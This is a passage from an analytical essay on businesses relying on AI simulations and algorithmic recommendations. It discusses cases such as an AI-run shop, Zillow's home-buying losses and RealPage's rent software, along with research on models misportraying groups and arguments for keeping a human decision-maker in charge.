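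The same article puts the shop's early loss at about $13,000. In September, an SFGATE headline relayed by Slashdot described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. Many new shops lose money at first, and nobody opened a similar one with a human manager for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that another agent there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas noticed both mistakes and put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. A company's mistake in choosing which country to enter is much harder to spot.

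Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, is more optimistic. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubts people could now run the vending machine much better, and that AI might be able to replace the people running a company like Walmart in about two years. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also admits that the agents do best in the simplest businesses. He advises large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the firm alongside the real one and see where it fails. This tests routine decisions well, because the company can compare the shadow's sales forecasts with actual sales. But if the shadow would have entered Canada and the company stayed out, the company can't tell from the comparison which decision was right.

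### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, is a well-known example of a company that staked a large business on a forecasting model. It was famous for its automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it began buying houses itself, renovating them and selling them on. It closed the home-buying business in November 2021.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, and it lost about $304 million on its home-buying programme because it had paid more than it now expected to get back, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. The company said it would cut a quarter of its staff. According to GeekWire, the chief executive said that Zillow couldn't accurately forecast house prices three to six months ahead, and that the business would be consistently profitable only if it grew much larger, which would put too much money at risk. He also mentioned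 shortages of labour and supplies, which Zillow had blamed for a pause in buying a few weeks earlier.

A model can be good at estimating what a house is worth today and still be poor at predicting its price in six months. A company that buys at the model's valuations can also overpay on average even if the errors are equally often too high and too low, because sellers choose which offers to accept. In a made-up example, the model values half the houses $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low, and 15% of owners accept the high offers but only 5% accept the low ones. Three-quarters of the houses the company buys will then be overpriced, and it will overpay by $10,000 on average. A back-test on all houses wouldn't reveal this loss, because it wouldn't show which owners would accept.

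The shareholders who later sued Zillow give a different account, which the US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). They allege that Zillow was falling behind its rivals and started a programme called Project Ketchup, in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. They also allege that Zillow cut its building contractors' pay and scope of work, and that many contractors then did less work or none, leaving Zillow with a backlog of unrenovated houses.

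These are allegations, and the order decided only that the investors could sue as a group. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 5 October 2026, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had supported Zillow's request.

Commentators often use Zillow as a warning against trusting algorithms. If the shareholders are right that managers overrode the algorithm to meet a growth target, Zillow is at least as much a warning about that. Either way, people chose to expand so quickly based on forecasts that hadn't been tested in such a market.

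Even Zillow's decision to close its home-buying business is hard to judge. GeekWire later reported that resale prices in the last quarter of 2021 were better than Zillow had expected, and that write-downs came to $405 million, $160 million less than the midpoint of its forecast range. The business still lost $881 million that year. Nobody knows what it would have earned or lost if Zillow had kept it running on a smaller scale.

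### The case for delegating more

Human strategists set a low standard for AI to beat. The investors in the start-up competition hardly agreed about which plans were good, and people directed Zillow's failed expansion. Managers also have time to study only a few options. Simile's chief executive told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that with a simulation "you can basically test out countless interventions". Csaszar and colleagues make a similar argument, using the example of a company that has AI generate and assess hundreds of product ideas, from which managers choose among the best.

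Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the profits of the possible options follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million. If a company picks whichever of *n* options looks best, and its estimates have a correlation *ρ* with the true profits, the option it picks will on average beat a randomly chosen one by

*ρ* × *m<sub>n</sub>* × $1 million,

where *m<sub>n</sub>* is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 0.85 for three draws and 2.5 for a hundred. Managers who study three options carefully, with a correlation of 0.7, gain about $590,000. A much cruder simulation, with a correlation of only 0.3, gains about $750,000 if it looks at a hundred.

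So a company can benefit from a simulation that is much worse than its managers at judging any single option. But the simulation beats the managers in this example only if its correlation is above about 0.24, and the company has no good way of measuring that correlation for strategic decisions. The hundred options also have to be really different. Csaszar and colleagues warn that models trained on past text may reproduce conventional strategies, and if rivals ask the same model, they may all get similar advice. The simulation is also likely to overrate the option it ranks highest, so the company should expect that option to do worse than forecast.

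A company can keep much of the simulation's benefit by using it to search for options and then testing the best few in other ways. Models can also criticize a strategy. When Csaszar and colleagues described a business school's new strategy to GPT-4 and asked for objections, it produced 15, including that a curriculum built around current technology could soon be out of date. They note that a model will readily contradict the chief executive. Dismissing a poor objection takes only a few minutes.

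### What is a trial with real customers worth?

Suppose the simulation's favourite option is a product launch that has a 20% chance of failing, and a failure would cost the company $10 million. A trial with real customers would cost $0.3 million and would reveal half of the failures in time to stop them. The trial prevents an expected loss of

0.20 × 0.5 × $10 million = $1 million,

which leaves $0.7 million after paying for it.

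Trials can also stop good products. If this one wrongly stopped 5% of the launches that would have succeeded, and a success is worth $5 million, the company would lose another $0.2 million (0.80 × 0.05 × $5 million), but the trial would still be worth running.

A good enough simulation could make the trial unnecessary. If the company knew that only 5% of the launches its simulation recommends fail, the trial would prevent an expected loss of $0.25 million, which is less than the trial costs. The company can find out the failure rate for new packages by counting failures, but it has to guess the rate for a strategic decision, which gives it less reason to skip the trial.

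The sum counts only the company's money. If a failed launch also cost customers and staff $4 million, for example through useless purchases and lost jobs, the trial would prevent another $0.4 million of expected losses, for a total of $1.4 million. If the trial cost $1.2 million, a company that looked only at its own accounts would reject it because it would save the company only $1 million, even though the total savings would exceed the cost.

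Some of these losses are hard to price. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker at Andon Market who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded of it. The dismissal may have been justified, but a worker has good reason to care whether the manager remembers the rules, and the shop's profit figures don't show whether it does.

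The calculation would also leave out the 220 poor customers who stop buying after the painkiller switch. The chain's profit on the product nearly triples, so the company would count the switch as a success, and a trial designed to detect only commercial failures wouldn't rule it out.

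## Who can be harmed when a company decides by simulation?

The extra profit from the painkiller switch comes from the chain's customers. Of the 2,000 poor buyers in the example, 1,780 keep buying at $4. If each of them buys a packet a month, together they pay about $42,700 more a year. The other 220 stop. One may lose a few minutes finding another $2 packet at a supermarket, and another may go without and lie awake with a bad back. The forecast covers neither outcome, because the chain asked its simulated customers only whether they would buy.

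Here the chain harmed people its simulation was wrong about. An accurate simulation can also do harm, because a company that knows its customers well can use that knowledge against them.

### Groups that models portray badly

When a language model answers as a member of some group, the answer may resemble what members of the group think, or only what outsiders imagine they think. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested which it resembles more. They studied 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities of race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they thought a member of a different group would. In the summer of 2023 the researchers told four language models, including GPT-4, to speak from the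 perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers at a time. They measured in six ways whether these answers were closer to the members' own or to the outsiders' imitations.

The researchers tested four models with six measures, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity on each question. When the question was what it is like to be such a person in American society, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of the 24 comparisons for a person with impaired vision, 16 for a non-binary person and 23 for a white person. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons for each identity, the count was 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people, but only 15 for white people. In one answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border properly, which is what a sighted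 person might imagine a blind person thinking about. The researchers found no such effect on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The likely cause is that online text seldom records who wrote it. A passage that mentions blind people may well have a sighted author, and a model trained on it learns that author's view. The researchers suggest that white people rarely remark on their own race, so people of other races write much of the text that calls somebody white.

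The models also *flattened* the groups, giving answers that varied less than those of real members on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Answers written as a non-binary person often included complaints that other people ignore their pronouns. The real participants were less uniform, and one used both "he" and "they".

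The researchers blame the flattening on the way models learn, which they say rewards the more probable answer, and they expect newer models to have the same trouble. That explanation is too simple. Suppose 60% of a group would give one answer and 40% another. A model that gives the first answer a probability of *p* has an average training loss of

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* is 0.6. So this part of the training rewards the right mixture, and some of the flattening must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the later training that turns a language model into a polite assistant. Newer models could therefore improve, although the Stanford twins built from demographic details alone still varied much less than people did.

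One partial remedy is to give the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", which usually brought its answers closer to those of real Black participants. Turning up the randomness of the output helped less, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

A company that relies on flattened personas will choose products for the typical member of each group. Some of the pharmacy's poor customers buy one packet a year, while others have arthritis and buy one every week, but a flat simulation predicts the same response to a price rise from both. The study did not include poverty among its 16 identities, so it doesn't show how badly models portray poor people in particular. But Columbia's twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, and a company could make the same kind of mistake when it closes a branch or shortens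 its opening hours.

### Being spoken for

Even if the simulation had been right about everyone, a poor customer could object that the chain consulted an imitation of her instead of asking her.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson connect this objection with a long history of well-meaning outsiders speaking for people who could have spoken for themselves. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of working with blind people.

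Part of the objection is that the company fails to learn what customers would have volunteered. A real customer might mention that she buys the painkiller for her mother, or that the next pharmacy is an hour away by bus. If the simulated customer's profile omits the bus journey, its answers probably will too. The rest of the objection applies even if the simulation is perfect. A customer who takes part in a decision can refuse to answer, ask for a reason, and complain to the local newspaper if the reason is poor. When the company simulates her instead, it gets her information but she can't do any of these things.

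Shops don't normally consult anyone before they change a price, and few customers feel wronged by that. The complaint that customers weren't consulted is weak for a new flavour of cough sweet, but it gets stronger as the product matters more and the alternatives become fewer. It is strongest when a company says it has listened to its customers but has only run a simulation.

A diligent supervisor doesn't remove the complaint. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it more important to ask whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and change it. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a whole life, such as a career, and a packet of painkillers is a small case by comparison. But Ji also observes that disadvantaged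 people are least able to cope when a decision goes wrong, and this applies to the pharmacy. Even if the category manager studied the file for a week, the 220 customers would have no way of telling her anything.

She could give them one cheaply by having the staff of five shops in poor districts ask buyers about the change. But once a simulation can produce answers in an afternoon, managers may see a week of asking people as a delay. Wang and her co-authors quote a warning from the scholar Geddes about predicting votes: "When prediction is cheap, allowing individuals to retain decisional autonomy will feel increasingly costly."

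### Weak moments and maximum prices

A chain that wants to sell more of the $4 painkiller could write 500 advertisements, show them all to simulated customers overnight and send out the one that sells best. This is fine if the winning advertisement explains the product clearly, but it might instead be one that reaches people at three in the morning, when they are in pain, and falsely tells them that stocks are running out. The manager may see only that advertisement 317 sold best. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to manipulate customers, because a search for the most effective message will pick a manipulative one if it sells best. A useful test is whether the message would still work on customers who knew why the company had chosen it.

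Digital twins hold data that could help a company sell to people by exploiting the mistakes they tend to make. According to Peng and colleagues, the profiles of the Columbia twins include each person's answers to 279 questions about personality, 85 about cognitive abilities and 48 from experiments on common errors of judgement.

Today's twins are probably not very useful for finding such messages, because they fail to reproduce several of the quirks that a manipulator would exploit. A company can also find them without AI, by testing advertisements on real customers. But real customers complain about a nasty message during testing, whereas simulated ones do so only if asked.

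Simulations could also help a company charge each group the most it will pay. Suppose 100 customers want the new painkiller, which costs the chain $2.80 and sells for $4. Eighty of them have cars and would shop elsewhere if the price rose above $4. The other 20 have no car and would pay up to $6. If the chain must charge everybody the same, its best price is $4, which earns a profit of $120. At $6 it would sell only 20 packets and earn $64. If it can use a simulation to identify the customers who have no alternative, it can charge them $6 and the others $4. It then earns $160, and the extra $40 comes entirely from the people without cars.

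People with little money may therefore pay more, because what someone will pay depends on how badly she needs the product and where else she can get it. Separate prices can also help the poor. If another 30 people could afford only $3 a packet, the chain could sell to them at that price and still earn 20 cents a packet, and they would get a product they would otherwise go without. A company that sets prices by group ought to find out whether the groups that pay more are the poorer ones.

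### Twins of people who never agreed

The people simulated by the Stanford and Columbia twins took part in research studies. Columbia's researchers published the twins' data but withheld the participants' identifiers, so other researchers can't contact them for new studies. A pharmacy chain could build twins from loyalty-card purchases without asking anyone. A customer who signed up for a discount on shampoo probably didn't expect the chain to build a copy of her and question it about her health.

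Real people get tired of questions, which gives them some protection. A customer can hang up when an interviewer asks about her debts, but a simulation of her will still produce an answer, and the company may act on it even if it is wrong.

Companies have long used sales records to predict what customers will do, so twins are partly a new form of an old practice. A twin that only contributes to an average over 10,000 customers has almost no effect on the person it imitates. Consent matters much more once the company uses the twin to decide what to offer that person or how much to charge her. But asking for consent can also bias the results, because the customers who refuse may be those who trust the company least, and a panel without them would make the company's plans look more popular than they are.

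### When competitors use the same system

If rival companies get similar advice from the same model, customers can lose their alternatives. Suppose a town has three pharmacies, each with a 20% chance of dropping its cheapest painkiller. If they decide independently, the chance that all three drop it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three follow the same recommendation, the chance is 20%. The average number of pharmacies that drop the product is the same in both cases, but a poor customer is 25 times as likely to find no cheap packet in town when the pharmacies follow the same recommendation.

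Each manager sees only their own file and might approve the change on the reasonable assumption that customers who leave can shop across the road. Buying from different vendors may not help much, because different language models can share the same errors. Several of the misportrayals that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson measured appeared in all four models they tested.

The best-documented dispute about shared recommendations concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The dispute involved no simulated customers, but a person had the formal right to reject each recommendation, as the category manager does. The US government alleged that this right meant little in practice.

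### RealPage and American rents

ProPublica reported in 2022 that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Renters soon sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, and in January 2025 it and ten states brought a wider complaint that added six landlords. The following account is based on the allegations in that complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025).

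RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for this kind of software. Landlords who used its two main products sent it confidential data every night, including the rents tenants had agreed to pay, discounts, and applications from new tenants. The software pooled competing landlords' data and used it to recommend a rent to each of them. A RealPage vice-president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". One landlord said it had always liked how another RealPage product used other subscribers' data, and called this "classic price fixing".

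Every morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, giving a specific business reason in writing for each. Preferring another price was not enough. A pricing adviser, usually from the software's vendor, RealPage, reviewed her reason. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss.

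The software could also approve its own recommendations through an "auto-accept" function, which by default allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. On a rent of $1,500, this is $45 in a day or $120 in a week without anyone reviewing the change. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch the function on with a limit of zero, so that it accepted no changes. After that, an adviser only had to argue for a higher limit. According to internal training material, the aim was for clients to have enough trust to let the function run with very wide limits, in effect accepting everything.

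RealPage denied that its software decides rents. In a June 2024 statement, before the federal suit, it said that its customers set their own prices, have "100% discretion to accept or reject" recommendations and are not penalized for declining them. It also said that other factors affect housing costs, such as a shortage of homes and higher mortgage rates. Earlier, RealPage (2022) had said publicly that landlords would typically follow 80 to 95% of recommendations over time, and that accepting every one might be a sign of using the software badly. It gave the example of landlords in Houston who capped rents after Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

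The acceptance rate in the complaint is lower. Landlords accepted only 40 to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, counting a final price within 1% of the recommendation as acceptance. Supervision looks fairly active by that measure, but the Justice Department replies that nearly 60% of prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%.

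Neither set of figures shows how much the software influenced rents. A manager who knew what nearby flats cost might often have chosen a rent within 5% of the recommendation without seeing it. The settlement of the renters' case uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13%, depending on the local market, so a manager could also have set a rent low enough to remove a small overcharge and still have been within 5% of the recommendation. Measuring the influence properly would require knowing what rent the manager would have chosen without the software.

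The federal case against RealPage ended in a settlement that a judge approved in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to the Justice Department, RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate recommendations, may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The law firm Reed Smith adds that RealPage may not require landlords to accept its prices, and that auto-accept must use limits set by the landlord. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing (Real Estate News, 2025).

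Other cases continue. Around the end of September 2026, a court refused to dismiss the states' case against RealPage, according to a press release from the Illinois Attorney General, one of the plaintiffs (*Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). RealPage had argued that the federal settlement left the states with nothing to sue about. In the District of Columbia's separate suit, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Monterose, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, 2026).

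The renters have settled with 41 landlords and property managers for $359.9 million, and a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026. Lawyers' fees and other costs reduce the sum to about $222 million, before the cost of administering the settlement, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. The 41 companies deny wrongdoing. RealPage is not part of the settlement, so the renters' claims against it continue. None of these courts has yet decided whether RealPage or the landlords broke the law.

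If the allegations are true, more careful property managers would not have prevented the harm. A manager could have checked every recommendation and correctly concluded that it was profitable for her building. The alleged harm came from basing recommendations on rivals' data and giving rivals similar advice, and her employer had no commercial reason to object to either. The federal settlement therefore restricts the data the software can use and how it is designed, and also protects the landlord's right to reject recommendations.

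A similar arrangement could arise if a vendor trained simulated customers on the confidential sales records of competing chains and then advised all of those chains on prices. Chains that only use the same public language model don't share confidential data, but their customers could still find the same change in every shop.

### When a group disappears from the data

A company that stops serving a group also stops collecting evidence about it. Before the painkiller switch, poor customers are 2,000 of the chain's 10,000 buyers, or 20%. Afterwards they are 1,780 of 9,700, or about 18%. If the chain makes five such decisions, and each drives away 11% of the poor customers and 1% of the others, about 1,100 poor customers will remain among 8,700 buyers, or 13%.

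The customers who remain are also unusual, because they have put up with five price rises. A simulation that learns from their purchases will learn that poor customers tolerate price rises, and a back-test on recent sales will seem to confirm it. The simulation's accuracy score may rise while the chain loses the customers whose behaviour the simulation got wrong. Something similar could happen with rents. RealPage's software collected newly signed leases, many of which followed its own recommendations, so a high rent it had recommended could become evidence for the next one.

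The chain can prevent this by continuing to sell the $2 packet in a few randomly chosen shops and comparing them with the rest. It can also call customers who have stopped using their loyalty cards. Both checks cost money and may produce evidence against a profitable decision, so a manager whose bonus depends on the margin has little reason to propose them.

### Is ordinary market research any better?

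Ordinary panels leave people out as well. Even Stanford's carefully recruited sample had far too few people who had not finished high school, and twins built from a panel will have the same gaps. But if only 12 of 1,000 real respondents are poor, researchers can count them and notice the gap. A company can create 2,000 poor simulated customers as easily as 20, which makes the results look complete although the company has learned nothing more about poor people.

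Another argument for simulation is that it can include people whom surveys seldom reach, such as patients with a rare disease. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that simulation may be reasonable when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when it supplements real participants, for instance in a pilot. But a model is likely to have the least information about some of the people who are hardest to reach. They note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and the training text is unlikely to represent these people. A simulation can still reveal possible problems, although the chain learns very little if it reveals none. For example, if a simulated patient with weak hands can't open the new childproof cap, the chain can ask two or three real patients to try it.

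Companies can also test harmful ideas on simulated customers without exposing real people to them, an advantage that Peng and colleagues mention. This is the most convincing of the three arguments. Suppose the chain is choosing between ten dosage labels for the new painkiller, and one of them leads some simulated customers to take twice the safe dose. The chain can reject that label before any real customer takes too many tablets because of it.

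Trusting the other nine labels would be much less safe. The Columbia twins often showed knowledge that real people lacked, so they might well understand a label that confuses a tired customer. If the chain printed one of the nine on every packet without further tests, it would be trying the label on real people for the first time, and on all of its customers at once. It should first ask a few dozen people to read the label and say how many tablets they would take, without having them take any.

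## Why should a person decide if the system predicts better?

Suppose the pharmacy chain fixes its simulation. The new version correctly forecasts that 220 poor customers and 80 others will stop buying the painkiller after the switch. Over two years of price changes, its forecasts have been closer to actual sales than the category manager's. It still recommends the switch, and the manager may wonder why her approval is needed.

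There are five main arguments for keeping a person in charge. She may notice errors and facts that the system misses. Somebody has to choose whose interests count, and a forecast can't do that. Customers who lose out deserve reasons from someone who can give them. When a person decides, somebody is answerable for the decision. And a company that stops making its own decisions may lose the skill to correct its system. Greater accuracy weakens the argument about errors but barely affects the arguments about interests and reasons.

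### Statistical rules against expert judgement

The case for letting the system decide draws on almost a century of research. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

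In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of statistical and expert predictions. After a later correction to one of them, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from diagnoses to bankruptcies. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. By that standard, the statistical method was better in 64 studies, the experts were better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64.

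In most of these studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The experts' experience and training made little difference. The eight studies in which the experts predicted better had nothing obvious in common, so a manager can't use them to tell whether experts do better in her field.

People often reject the better forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, in which the task was to predict either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether to earn a bonus from a statistical model's forecasts or from a person's, usually their own. The human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90 to 97% more for the airline passengers.

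Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both the model and the person forecast, 83% saw the model do better, but even these participants were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast. Watching a person make mistakes had no comparable effect. The participants were mostly students and online workers betting a few dollars, so the results don't show how a manager would behave with her job at stake. But a manager who sees the simulation fail badly once may well go back to her own, worse forecasts.

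Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people overcome this reluctance and use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A company could win its managers over by letting them move each forecast up or down by one percentage point, but this wouldn't give them much authority. With the original painkiller forecast, the manager could have raised the predicted loss of poor customers only from 3% to 4%, when the true figure was 11%.

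Dawes (2005), in *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work*, argues that professionals owe their clients the best available predictions, so it is unethical to rely on intuition when a tested statistical rule predicts better. Suppose the chain can phone only 1,000 of the patients who seem likely to stop taking a medicine. A formula's list includes 300 patients who would have stopped without a call, while a list the manager makes from experience includes 250. If she insists on her own list, she keeps her authority, but 50 fewer patients get a call they need.

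The argument for letting the system decide because it predicts better depends on the company using the predictions to benefit the people they are about. A doctor who predicts better can usually treat better. But a shop can use better predictions to raise prices for customers who have nowhere else to go, and those customers would be better off if a manager ignored the forecast.

The argument also holds only if somebody has tested the rule. Dawes says that any change to a statistical rule should be evaluated in the same way as the rule itself. The chain in the example can appeal to this research because it has two years of comparisons with real sales, but a company can't do so if it has only a vendor's figure for agreement with survey answers.

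### Errors and broken legs

The most familiar argument for human authority can be set out like this:

1. The system will sometimes be wrong because it lacks a fact or misinterprets one.
2. A supervisor's corrections will do more good than the mistakes she introduces.
3. Therefore she should have the power to override the system.

Both sides accept that systems make mistakes, but they disagree about whether a human supervisor's corrections do more good than harm. Meehl gave an example that supports letting the supervisor intervene. A formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast, so anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

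Grove and Meehl answer with simple arithmetic. Suppose a formula and an expert each make 100 yes-or-no predictions, and the formula gets 70 right and the expert 66. They agree in 80 cases and are right in 58 of those. In each of the other 20 cases, one of them must be right, so to reach their totals the formula must be right in 12 and the expert in 8. An expert who is less accurate overall must therefore be wrong in most of the cases where they disagree with the formula, however good their reasons seemed.

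People remember successful overrides more easily than failed ones. Grove and Meehl quote an old remark that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss." Eggert (2024), in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported an American missile. He judged correctly that it was a false alarm and disobeyed protocol, which probably prevented a nuclear war. People rarely tell stories about the many others who overruled an instrument and were wrong.

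In the same example, a few overrides can improve the results. Suppose two of the 20 disagreements are real broken legs, and the expert is right about both. If the expert overrides the formula only in those two cases, correct predictions rise from 70 to 72, more than either achieves alone. Grove and Meehl accept this possibility but recommend a high threshold for overriding. They note that a hip cast is easy to verify and everyone agrees on what it prevents, whereas most of the special circumstances experts cite are hard to verify and have uncertain effects.

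The category manager can apply this test. If a pharmacist tells her that the only other shop in a poor district closed last week, she can check whether it did, and the closure obviously matters to people who would have bought a $2 packet there. A feeling that the chain's customers are loyal doesn't pass the test.

As the system improves, the supervisor has less to correct. If the chain gives it a daily list of shop closures, the pharmacist's news is no longer a reason to override it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better than the people and raised it where the AI wasn't. A supervisor who improves this year's forecasts could therefore make next year's worse.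 If correcting forecasts were the only reason to keep her in charge, a sufficiently accurate system would remove the need for her.

### Choosing whose interests count

The argument from interests applies even if the system's forecasts are perfect. To choose between two courses of action, somebody has to weigh how each would affect different people, and a forecast of those effects doesn't determine how much each effect should count.

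If each of the 10,000 buyers buys one packet a month, the switch raises the chain's profit by $7,640 a month, or about $35 for each of the 220 poor customers who stop buying. These figures follow from the forecast, but they don't establish whether $35 a month is enough to justify one person losing a cheap painkiller.

The chain also has options besides accepting or rejecting the recommendation. Suppose it could keep the $2 packet in its poorest districts, and the system forecasts that this would retain 150 of the 220 customers and reduce the gain by $1,500 a month. The chain would be paying $10 a month for each customer it kept. A better simulation would help by estimating that cost more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide whether to pay it.

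The system's recommendation depends on how it values poor customers. If nobody has told it that losing them matters, it counts each loss as only the $1.20 a month that the customer would have brought in. So the manager can accept the forecast and still override the recommendation. The studies of expert judgement don't count against her, because they measured how often experts predicted correctly, not how well they chose between one person's interests and another's. She objects to the trade-off and should say so. If she blocks the switch by pretending to expect a loss of 30% of buyers, she damages the record that the chain needs for judging future forecasts.

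People also make value judgements before there is a forecast. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that no algorithmic decision is free of values, because people make such judgements when they collect data, build models and interpret the results. Ji gives the example of systems that treat a person's need as a predicted cost. The chain made a similar choice when it forecast how many buyers it would lose rather than how many people would go without pain relief.

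The system might also predict value judgements, for example that 70% of the public would find the switch acceptable, or that the manager would approve it after a week's thought. Such forecasts could be informative, but someone would still have to decide whether majority opinion, or the manager's own, should settle the matter. The 30% who disagree may include most of the people who would have to pay for the switch.

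This argument shows that people must choose the trade-off. It doesn't show that the category manager must approve every recommendation, because the director could choose the trade-off in advance, for instance by ordering the system never to recommend a change that makes more than 50 poor customers give up a basic medicine. The director may also choose badly, because he wants the margin. The argument doesn't show that his values are better than those of the customers, who would probably choose differently.

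Eggert raises a related difficulty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments and campaigners often demand that such weapons stay under "meaningful human control". Eggert argues that this control does less than people assume to solve each of three problems: compliance, dignity and responsibility.

The compliance problem is that a weapon may be unable to follow the laws of war because, for example, it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. A person in control could stop an unlawful attack. But Eggert points out that some lawful killing in war is still morally wrong, so perfect compliance with the law wouldn't be enough. People would first have to work out which principles the weapon should follow.

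Wilson and colleagues recognise all three problems in civilian fields such as health care and finance, and the compliance problem can easily arise in a pharmacy. Dropping a cheap painkiller may well be legal, so a manager told only to check that the switch breaks no law or company policy can conscientiously approve it without considering the 220 customers. Somebody also has to tell her what else she is supposed to protect.

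### Reasons and dignity

One of those customers might ask why the chain dropped the packet, and the argument from reasons starts from her question. Someone who bears a serious loss because of another's decision may ask for the reasons. A proper answer has to come from someone who understands them, stands by them, and could help change the decision if they turned out to be bad. A program can't do all of this, so a person should be in charge.

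A language model may write a clearer explanation than the manager. But that explanation may have little to do with the calculation that produced the recommendation, and the model has no authority to bring the packet back if the customer makes a good objection. People also invent reasons after deciding, so putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee an honest answer. If the manager says only that the system recommended the switch, the customer still doesn't know why the chain decided her loss was acceptable.

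Grove and Meehl consider the complaint that statistical prediction treats people as objects and takes away their dignity. They reply that choosing a treatment and talking to the patient are separate activities. A doctor can prescribe penicillin because studies show it works better than another drug, and still be kind to the patient. They also imagine a doctor who refuses to tell a patient how often an operation succeeds because every patient is unique. The patient would be right to object, because he needs the success rate to decide whether to have the operation.

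So a person who owes someone reasons can use a statistical forecast she didn't make. The patient can accept a success rate as a reason because the operation is for his own benefit. But if the manager tells the painkiller customer that the forecast was accurate to within one buyer, she learns that the chain knew she would stop buying, which gives her more reason to complain.

The dignity problem is more serious for weapons, because the decisions are about killing. Many critics hold that only a human can understand what it means to take a life, so leaving the decision to an algorithm is an affront to the victim's dignity. Eggert doesn't dismiss this objection but doubts that human control would solve the problem. People who understand what a life is worth can still be cruel, and machines at least don't feel anger or a desire for revenge. If machines would also kill fewer innocent people, insisting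 on a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths. Eggert suggests that critics may really care about whether someone involved can recognise the victims and feel guilt or regret.

Eggert's doubt also applies to a packet of painkillers, though much less is at stake. A manager who signs after three hours without thinking about the poor customers has shown them no more respect than if the software had decided alone. Under the requirement to give reasons, she must do more, because she cannot answer the customer honestly unless she has considered what the switch would do to people like that customer.

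### Who can answer for the decision?

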